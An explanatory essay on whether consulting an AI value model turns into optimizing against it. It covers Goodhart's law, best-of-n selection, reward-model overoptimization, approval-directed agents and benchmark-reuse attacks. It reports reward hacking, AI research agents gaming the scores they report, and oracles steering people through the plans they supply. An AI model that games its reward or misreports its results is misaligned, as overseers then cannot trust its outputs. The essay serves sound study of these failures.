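# Does advisory use of an AI value model turn into optimization in practice?

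## What is the difference between consulting a value model and optimizing against it?

A value model rates options, such as plans or policies, by how good they are. One way to build one is to train a language model to predict idealized approval, meaning what people would approve of if they were better informed and had reflected longer. In advisory use, someone making a decision considers the model's rating along with other reasons. In optimized use, a search or a training process looks for whatever gets the highest rating. Advisory use looks safer, since a hard search will find bad plans that the model mistakenly rates highly, along with good ones. It is less clear whether that advantage lasts once people come to rely on the ratings.

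Suppose a hospital board has to set next year's budget. The finance staff write three drafts, and the board asks a value model to rate them. One draft rates slightly higher than the others. The board members look at the ratings, argue, call the head of nursing and vote. A year later, the hospital buys a planning system that generates a million budgets, rates each one with the same unchanged value model and keeps the one with the highest rating.

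### What the ratings stand in for

People often choose badly by their own standards, which is a problem if the board simply asks its members what they like. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) give the example of someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but does not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin go. They propose software modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-ethical fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The software differs from Firth's observer in ranking options by the user's own moral principles, and it leaves the choice to the user.

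The AI researcher Paul Christiano stated the idea more formally in *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. He defines V(a) as how good a human operator would judge an action *a* to be "upon reflection". The required reflection is modest because V rates actions. Judging a whole future, perhaps billions of years long, might require the operator to become a radically different and wiser person, whereas judging an action requires knowing only what the AI system knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, the operator can approve of opening the likelier box without learning where the diamond is. Similarly, a hospital board can ask which budget looks best on the available evidence without knowing how the winter will turn out.

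Even so, the rating is only a proxy for idealized approval, which nobody can measure. A developer has to train the model on judgments that real people made after limited thought, and Christiano expects "reflection" in practice to mean something like a week of work with the help of existing AI systems. Different ways of informing and improving a person may also lead to different verdicts. So a rating can differ from what the idealized people would say, and their judgment can itself be a poor guide to what is good.

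Researchers have hardly tested models of idealized approval. Most of the relevant evidence concerns reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score the outputs of language models, and it applies only by analogy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) treat all reward models as imperfect, because good human labels are scarce and broad aims are hard to quantify. A working moral advisor shows how easily a proxy score can replace the goal it stands for. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, built one from several language models and compared four versions, with 500 runs each. Spreading the reasoning over several models was associated with higher scores for justification and for agreement with ethical norms. But the advisor's own models did the scoring, with no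 human ethicists involved, and Kim and Ahn state that the scores do not establish that the advice was right.

### What changes when the search begins

In the same Arbital essay, Christiano defines an optimizer as a box that takes a description of a function and finds an input on which the function has a high value. Here the function is the value model. The hospital had no optimizer in its first year, but the planning system is one.

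The most obvious change is in who or what produces the options. The finance staff know the hospital and want a budget that will work, so they discard absurd ideas before the value model rates anything. A planning system discards them only if its designers have built in constraints that rule them out.

The number of candidates also matters. Three drafts make three pairs, so the model can give the board at most three wrong comparisons. A million budgets make roughly 500 billion pairs, and the search selects the budget with the highest rating, even if that rating is wrong.

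A planning system might draw its million budgets blindly, or it might learn from the ratings so far and adjust its next proposals. If it learns, whatever earned a high rating becomes more common among the candidates, including features the value model overrated. The system may then need far fewer than a million attempts to find a budget that the model seriously overrates.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make part of this distinction precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses a true ranking, even though it ignores a third of the value. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning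 the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which reverses the true ranking.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some reversal always exists over the full range of policies that may mix actions with any probabilities, unless the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies, an imperfect but useful proxy without any reversals exists, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes in a corrected statement of the theorem.

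This result gives the hospital board only limited reassurance. The theorem guarantees that a harmless proxy exists, not that anyone has trained it, and it holds for any finite set of options, including a million budgets. A short list helps by leaving fewer comparisons to get right. Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned reward functions may serve better as aids to learning a policy than as specifications to optimize. They also concede that their definition is strict, since one reversed pair counts against a proxy however unlikely a search is to find it.

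Capability has a similar effect to numbers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed proxy for what their designer wants from the outcome. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent tends to bring about catastrophe, while simple or random behavior under the same proxy is safe. In their example, a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a change accepted if it acted at random, let alone cause a blackout. They also prove that, in their model, the right limit on capability gives valuable outcomes rather than merely harmless ones. The catastrophe result depends on the proxy carrying too little information about the designer's preferences, which they argue is true of any practical objective.

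### Goodhart's law and its variants

This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once authorities used them for control. The best-known version is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, a wording that *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern. This slogan covers several mechanisms without distinguishing them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

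In *regressional* Goodhart, a rating equals true quality plus random error, so choosing the highest rating selects for both quality and lucky error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of a budget's lead over the mean rating is error. A draft two points ahead is about one point better, and a search winner ten points ahead is about five points better. The board will get a worse budget than the rating suggested, but still a better one than it would have had by choosing at random. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a user who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount them.

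*Extremal* Goodhart is worse. It occurs when selection reaches options so unusual that the old relation between rating and quality no longer holds. Suppose that, among the budgets in the training data, lower administrative spending went with better care, and the model learned a nearly linear relation. A search can then lead to a hospital with no billing office. The relation can also fail because the system behaves differently at extremes, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Discounting for noise does not help much, since the familiar cases contain little information about the unfamiliar ones. Ordinary staff drafts protect against this failure better than against the others, because people rarely write budgets that far from anything a hospital has tried.

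In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal. For example, diligent staff tend to write both careful costings and long contingency plans, so a long contingency plan is a fair sign of a good budget. A generator that attaches one to every budget raises the ratings without improving the costings. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't increase what the pupils have learned.

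*Adversarial* Goodhart is deliberate gaming by someone with other aims. A department head who knows how the value model rates budgets can word a bid to suit it. If the hospital ties the head's bonus to the rating, it creates an incentive to do this, as colonial authorities in India supposedly did when they paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Gaming can distort the ratings of even three drafts, so a short list written by humans does not fully protect against it.

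*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that optimizing a proxy more strongly does not always reduce what people care about, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. A proxy therefore needs validation under the selection it will guide. If the hospital has checked the value model only against budgets its staff wrote, it doesn't know much about how the model will rate the best of a million budgets.

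### Oracles and approval-directed agents

The hope of getting a powerful system's judgment without giving it control predates language models. In the mailing-list message *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) discussed an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that would only answer questions. He thought it might be easier to specify how to answer a question within limits (five seconds of computing, certain circuits and sources, ten printed pages) than how to remake the world in line with humanity's wishes. People could then ask what would happen if they took various steps, and decide for themselves.

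Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering, thought an Oracle much easier to build than the alternative, but warned that anyone who asks it for a plan allows it to "optimise reality to the maximum degree permitted by using you as intermediary". Bostrom replied mostly about who should be allowed to ask, and argued that an unwise questioner would otherwise build something more dangerous. That doesn't answer Wilson's point, because an Oracle that supplies plans generates candidates as well as giving advice, and a person who carries out its plans adds little restraint. A model that only rates other people's plans has a narrower role.

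Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents Christiano's proposal for an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano argues that such an agent fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes lackadaisical, whereas an agent with a wrong goal might work against its users and hide that it is doing so.

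Arthur, however, picks the top-rated action himself, so he is optimizing for human approval rather than advising. Christiano acknowledges that Hugh might give a high rating to an action he does not understand, and that an agent that maximizes approval could find and take that action. Christiano suggests having Arthur choose his internal steps by approval too, since Hugh would not approve of a search for his own errors. He thinks the most important question the proposal leaves open is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent this way.

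Adding a human check at the end may not fix the problem either. Arbital's essay on abstract approval-direction warns that when a system optimizes actions for a human's approval, just looking at those actions may distort the human's judgment. Even if the hospital board kept its vote on the winner of the million budgets, it would be voting on a document that a search had selected for looking good.

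### What counts as collapse

Advice is meant to affect decisions. If the ratings never changed a budget, the hospital would have no reason to pay for the model. "Optimization pressure" is how far the ratings shift what gets done from what would have been done without them. Some pressure is present whenever advice works, so the important questions are how much there is and whether anyone chose that amount.

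Khalaf and colleagues describe a turning point that is a useful marker of the difference. They study best-of-*n*, which means drawing *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest rating, along with some related methods. In the pattern that worries them, true quality rises with selection up to the turning point and then falls, while the ratings keep rising. They call this pattern inevitable in their abstract, but under the assumptions of their theorem, quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and recover later. Whether there is a turning point therefore has to be checked in each case, and its position depends on how the ratings err as well as on the number of candidates.

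Advisory use *collapses* if it reaches the turning point, or if it becomes training or search without anyone having decided that it should. If a board picks the top-rated of three drafts and gets a somewhat better budget, the ratings have influenced its decision, but its advisory use has not collapsed. A board that openly votes to buy the planning system has chosen optimization, perhaps unwisely. But if the finance office starts feeding rated drafts back into the software that writes the next ones, and the board still believes it is taking advice, advisory use has collapsed even before the budgets get worse. The fact that advice has effects is not enough to support the broader claim that all consequential use is optimization.

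A hospital might move from consulting a value model to optimizing against it in four ways. Its staff may keep revising a draft budget and querying the model until the rating goes up. A software supplier may train its budget-writing model on the ratings. The board may stop arguing and making phone calls, and adopt whichever budget the model rates highest. Or hundreds of hospitals may consult the same value model while funders and consultants copy the budgets that rate well, so that highly rated budgets spread through the whole system even though no single hospital ran a search for them.

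## How much selection can a value model's ratings bear?

A hospital board choosing among a few rated budget drafts and a system keeping the best of a million are both selecting by rating. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, can put both on the same scale. Here it compares the budgets the hospital would adopt if it picked a draft at random with those it would adopt if it always picked the highest-rated draft.

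Selection multiplies the probability that the hospital adopts a given budget by some factor. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these factors, weighted by how often the hospital adopts each budget under selection. It is measured in nats. If selection made every adopted budget about 2.7 times as likely as before, the divergence would be one nat.

Each possible budget has a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, the share of drafts it outscores. Without selection, every percentile is equally likely. The best of *n* independent drafts lands at percentile *u* with density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the *n* drafts can land there while the other *n* − 1 land below it. At the top, this is *n* times the density without selection. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, averaged over the best-of-*n* distribution, is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

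Many researchers treated this expression as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its example is a generator with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the pool grows. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice in the pool, which is a fair assumption for long documents such as budgets.

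### A flaw in one draft out of 10,000

Suppose one draft budget in 10,000 leaves out the billing office, and the value model rates any such draft above all others. Best-of-*n* then selects a flawed draft whenever the pool of *n* contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Candidates | Divergence, at most | Chance that the flaw is in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.04% |
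| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | over 99.99% |

The first row is the best argument for a short list. However the board chooses among four independent drafts, it is at most four times as likely to end up with any given kind of budget as it would be if it took one draft at random. This limit holds even if the value model is badly wrong, and the board doesn't need to know what the model's errors are. But the limit is only useful against flaws that are rare among the drafts. If half of the drafts contain a misleading contingency plan, a short list gives little protection against it.

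Testing the value model in advance may not reveal the flaw. A hospital that checked the ratings of 500 drafts would have a 95% chance of never encountering it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. If two raters differ only in how they treat the top share δ of candidates, best-of-*n* gives nearly the same average quality with both until *n* approaches 1/δ. They also note that a best-of-64 winner comes from the top 1% of candidates about half the time. An accuracy score averaged over all candidates is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the ones that a large search will pick.

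### Why a small divergence can hide a disaster

A safe limit set in nats could work for best-of-*n*, where both columns of the table rise together, but it fails as a general rule. Suppose a generator drafts normally nine times in ten and writes the flawed budget the tenth time. The flaw is now 1,000 times as common as before, yet the divergence from normal drafting is only 0.60 nats, less than for picking the best of four. Divergence is an average over all budgets, so a huge change in the probability of one rare budget can produce a smaller divergence than best-of-4's modest changes to nearly all of them.

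Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the same point that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a language model's behavior with little KL divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization, so they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

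*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) presents a more worrying theoretical result. Developers often penalize a model for diverging from its starting point, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if very large rating errors are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high ratings despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested appeared not to have such errors, but the researchers expect that future sources of reward might.

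Average quality can mislead in the same way. Suppose that, compared with no selection, choosing from 1,000 drafts makes an ordinary budget 2 points better, but a budget that omits the billing office is 10 points worse. The average result is still about 0.9 points better, although nearly one hospital in ten adopts a ruinous budget. A hospital could therefore stay below the turning point, where average quality starts to fall, and still run a risk that its board would never accept.

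### When more selection makes things worse

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under best-of-*n*, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout as *n* grows or has a single peak or trough. They assume that the candidates are independent draws from an unchanging generator, that no two outputs get the same rating, and that true quality has an upper and a lower limit.

Which of the four patterns described earlier occurs depends on whether higher-rated options are truly better at the bottom of the rating scale and at the top. A rise followed by a fall, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking, occurs if a higher rating indicates a better option among low-rated options but a worse one among the top-rated.

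In one of their examples, true quality rises with the rating up to about the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the very top. If the best possible option scores 1, their formula gives an average of 0.19 for a single random draw and 0.50 for the highest-rated of four. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates and falls to 0.03 with 1,000, far worse than choosing at random.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that budgets rated in the bottom half are bad, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, and those above the 99th are bad, except for the top 0.01%, which are good. If the highest-rated draft is adopted, the chance that it is good is 49% with one draft, 92% with seven, about 10% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in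 which the best-of-*n* curve turns no more often than true quality does as the rating rises. If true quality never falls as the rating rises, selection never makes the average worse, however many candidates there are.

Whether quality declines with more selection depends largely on the rater's biggest errors. Gui and colleagues show that more selection keeps helping if errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for good and bad drafts. If extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, the top-rated draft in a large enough search is on average no better than a random one. Even with bell-curve errors, the top-rated draft can be worse than a random one if the ratings are noisiest for bad drafts.

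Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the trouble starts for questions with right and wrong answers. They suppose that right answers get higher ratings on average, but that the ratings of wrong answers are more spread out. With few candidates the averages matter most, and a right answer usually wins. With many, the spread matters more, because the highest-rated wrong answer is an extreme outlier. For bell curves the two sides draw level at roughly

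*n*\* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

Suppose that right answers are rated one point higher than wrong ones on average, and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover, where wrong answers catch up, comes at about 7 candidates. At 1.25 it comes at about 3,000, and at 1.2 at about 270,000. These are rough estimates, and accuracy doesn't peak exactly at the crossover. Still, they suggest that nobody can predict a safe number of candidates without knowing the spread of the ratings very precisely.

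### What the measured curves look like

The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained reward models of various sizes, most of them much smaller, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then used these proxies to choose answers and scored the chosen answers with the large model. As they selected harder, the large model's scores rose at first and later fell.

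For best-of-*n*, the gain in true quality fitted the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still predicted the scores well when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve is a parabola in *d*, so the gain returns to zero at twice the peak's *d*, which is four times its KL divergence. If quality peaked at 19 candidates (2 nats), it would fall back to its starting level at about 8,100 (8 nats).

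Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. All these scores measure agreement with the large reward model, so the experiment doesn't capture any gap between that model and what people want. For a value model, that gap may be large.

Later experiments with objectively correct answers have found steep declines in some cases. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and let a reward model pick one. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 candidates. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. (They also tested a form of pessimistic selection, which marks down unusual answers and reduced these losses.)

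Other combinations of generator and rater hold up much better under selection. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on the same kind of school problems, with a larger generator and up to 256 answers per problem, and found no clear decline. They also examined public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-rated eighth of answers was no worse than average. The other six were all in one programming task. In one of them, accuracy peaked at two candidates and then fell by about 6 percentage points. In three others, choosing between just two programs already lowered accuracy. These results do not show what would happen with 1,000 answers, but they do not support a general rule that selection soon backfires.

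The peak in accuracy can also move when the generator and the reward model stay the same. In one of Gui and colleagues' tests, a reward model scored mathematics answers without the questions. The peak moved from 64 candidates to 4, and accuracy then fell by 6 percentage points by 256 candidates. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the question was hidden in a way that kept the conversation's layout intact, so the change in layout may have been partly responsible for the decline. If a hospital rewords its request to the value model, an earlier estimate of the peak may no longer apply.

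Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao's, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and saw several of the patterns in their theorem. Reward hacking was more pronounced when they reversed a quarter of the training labels at random and when the reward model had less training data. Some reward models made the selected answers worse from the start, and a few recovered at high *n*. Their method for locating the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of options whose true quality is known, which is hard to get for idealized approval.

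The same kind of error appears outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, selecting from a larger pool increasingly yields actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-*n* also remains open to reward hacking when success is measured by head-to-head wins instead of an average score.

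### When the ratings hardly help at all

Four candidates are usually too few for a rare flaw to matter, but the ratings may still not improve the choice. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different language models. Each prompt had four answers of similar quality, all from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data.

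Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. That answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

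The overall figure was higher because some prompts get better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. A judge can get a good overall correlation by identifying which prompts got good answers, but that doesn't help it choose among answers to a single prompt. Similarly, a value model might correctly rate budgets from large teaching hospitals higher, on average, than those from small rural ones, and still be unable to identify the best of one rural hospital's drafts.

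Coarse scoring made matters worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about 67% of the time, which left many choices to chance. Landesberg therefore asked GPT-5 to compare answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, it captured 61.2% of the possible gain this way, up from 21.1% with scoring. Both figures are somewhat inflated because one answer was deliberately bad in 500 of the pairs. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four.

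Direct comparison was less successful in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain this way, compared with 26.2% when it scored the answers separately. GPT-5 also did worse, capturing 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores, though on only 40 prompts. For a board with four drafts, asking for comparisons may not fix a weak rater.

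Five other judges, scoring answers separately on a shared sample of 500 prompts, captured between 18.6% and 69.4% of the possible gain. GPT-5.2 captured the most, so the 21.0% is not a limit on what language models can do. The reference scores are imperfect, and a value model has the harder task of predicting judgments that nobody has made yet.

Landesberg's main test applied very little optimization pressure (0.64 nats), and GPT-5's choices were still slightly better than random ones. The ratings contained too little information about which answer to choose. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a correlation of about 0.42 among answers to the same prompt to capture half of the possible gain from choosing among four candidates. To find out whether a value model is that good, a hospital would have to test it on competing drafts of the same budget and leave out obviously bad ones. When Landesberg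 added deliberately bad answers to the test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it had become no better at telling the good answers apart.

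## Do repeated queries to a value model add up to optimization?

In best-of-*n*, nobody looks at a rating until all the candidates exist. Staff in a finance office will probably get a rating for one draft, change something and ask again instead.

Suppose the value model overrates ten features of a budget, such as a long contingency plan, and each adds a point to the rating. If each feature appears in half of all drafts, independently of the others, an office that writes drafts without looking at the ratings would need 1,024 drafts, on average, to produce one with all ten. An office that starts from a draft with none of them, adds the features one at a time and keeps each one that raises the rating would need only 11 ratings.

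Queries are *adaptive* when someone chooses them based on earlier answers. Adaptive queries can apply much more optimization pressure than the same number of independent ones, so the number of queries is a poor measure of that pressure. Most of the theory about adaptive queries concerns a different kind of rater, the test sets that machine-learning researchers reuse.

### Why reusing a test set is risky

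Researchers usually set aside some labelled data, called the holdout or test set, to measure how accurate a finished model is. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this measurement is valid because the model does not depend on the test data. The model loses that independence if researchers use its score to improve it and then test it on the same data. The paper cites a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, in which an analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome and then fits a regression to the same data using only those variables. The regression finds significant relationships even when none exist.

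Independent queries are much safer. With a test set of 4,000 questions, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that a single model's measured accuracy is within 2.1 percentage points of its true accuracy. For 1,000 models, all chosen before anyone sees a score, every measurement is within 3.6 points with the same probability. For a million models the margin is only 4.7 points, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

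The bound no longer applies once someone uses the scores to design the next model. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) summarizes the worst case for such adaptive queries. Under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can use *n* test questions to give even roughly accurate answers to more than about *n*² queries.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

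Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, lets participants submit predictions repeatedly and shows their scores on a public leaderboard. It calculates those scores from part of the test data and uses the rest for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a participant could climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. In their simulation there are 12,000 yes-or-no labels to predict, of which 4,000 count towards the public score. The participant doesn't know which ones. The attack has four steps:

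1. Submit many lists of answers, choosing every answer by a coin toss.
2. Note the public score of each list.
3. Throw away the lists that got fewer than half of the scored labels right.
4. For each label, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets 50% of the scored labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The lists kept after the third step average about 50.6%. This tiny advantage applies to every scored label, and a majority vote amplifies it. With 1,000 random lists, about 500 are kept, and their majority vote gets about 61% of the scored labels right. It gets only 50% of the other 8,000 right, since the scores contained no information about them.

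Picking the best of the 1,000 random lists would give a public score of about 52.6%. The attack uses the same 1,000 scores and gains about four times as much, although only its final submission depends on earlier scores. Its false gain grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of scored labels.

### Reporting only clear records

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits the feedback participants get. It compares each submission's score with the participant's best score so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the participant sees it, rounded. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again.

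This hides nearly all of the lucky random lists. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a participant can set only about 100 records, however many submissions they make. There are therefore relatively few possible sequences of feedback, and Blum and Hardt apply the bound for independent queries to all of them at once. They prove that the best reported score is off by at most (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. Under a version of the same attack adapted to do more damage, the Ladder's reported score was no further off than the score of the luckiest of *k* random lists would be.

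The protection has limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Hardt later found an attack that considerably biases the Ladder's scores and showed that adding random noise to the comparisons and the reported scores defends against it.

### Several criteria bring the problem back

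The Ladder depends on everyone agreeing on what "best" means, and a hospital board may not agree. One budget might be the cheapest, another the safest for patients, and a third the best compromise. A single overall score might let only one of them set a record, but if users can choose how to weight cost and safety, all three can.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out how many test questions an evaluator needs to keep all of its answers accurate, for a fixed level of accuracy and confidence. In their model, a developer submits *k* systems, each scored on *d* criteria, and a user may ask for any weighting of the criteria. The evaluator reports only the best score so far under that weighting.

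If the number of criteria is fixed, the amount of data needed grows as log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, as it does for independent queries. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the amount grows as √*k*, which is as bad as for adaptive queries in general. Between these two cases, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32.

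The proof shows that, with enough criteria, a developer can prepare a long series of systems, each of which beats all the earlier ones under some weighting. Every submission then sets a record under its own weighting, and the reported record reveals how lucky that submission was on this particular test set. The developer can combine this information across submissions, just as the majority-vote attacker does. Naming only the winner, without its score, doesn't remove the √*k* dependence.

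Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four benchmarks for language models. They chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of random "routers", each sending some questions to one model and the rest to the other. They then combined the routers that looked promising from the feedback into a final router by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback. With "records only", they saw a router's overall score only if it beat every earlier one. With "task profiles", they saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one.

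They ran 250 trials per benchmark and checked the results on held-back questions. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-back questions. The table gives its 90th percentile, in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against real models on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones.

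| Benchmark | Submissions | Score gap: task profiles | Score gap: records only | False winners: task profiles | False winners: records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 32,768 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95% | 49% |

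No final router came first on the held-back questions in any trial. On HELM Lite, which has ten criteria, task-profile feedback revealed nearly 13,000 of the random routers on average, while records-only feedback revealed almost none. But on LiveBench, where the reused part had only 204 questions, records-only feedback produced many false winners.

On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a percentage point cut false winners to 67% with task profiles and 8% with records only. But larger margins can hide real improvements.

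These are deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers run into the problem. Still, their result suggests that a hospital should be careful about asking for separate ratings of factors such as cost, safety and staffing. Separate ratings make the advice more useful, but they also give anyone revising a budget more scores to optimize for.

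### Reuse in practice

Ordinary reuse of test data has done less harm than the theory allows. Allouah and Duchi recount that when researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark developers had used for years, accuracy shifted but the models' relative progress stayed largely the same. A review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting, meaning gains that exist only on the reused data.

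Blum and Hardt found the same in a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, where replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder barely changed the rankings. They suggest that participants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Allouah and Duchi's results weaken this explanation for benchmarks with many criteria.

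Automated search can also be fairly harmless. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) tests methods that choose learning algorithms and their settings over 200 rounds. Scores improved together on the data that guided the search and on separate test data, with only small gaps between them. For the choice of settings, both scores stopped improving at the same time, which suggests that the methods ran out of useful options before they could overfit much.

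AI agents that do open-ended research have a worse record. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In those experiments, choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to repeated use of the validation data. Some of the gap would exist without either cause, because choosing entries by the score that decides the medals is bound to help. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studies coding agents that develop game-playing programs. It reports that the evidence these agents gathered to check their own work behaved as the theory of reused test sets predicts.

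Commercial competition can distort a leaderboard without any adaptive queries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4. This is best-of-*n* selection, since a company can enter all the versions at once and doesn't need one version's score to design another.

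To measure the benefit of multiple submissions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference, and a company that published only the higher score would benefit from that chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that difference may be real. Their simulations also show the top score rising with the number of versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

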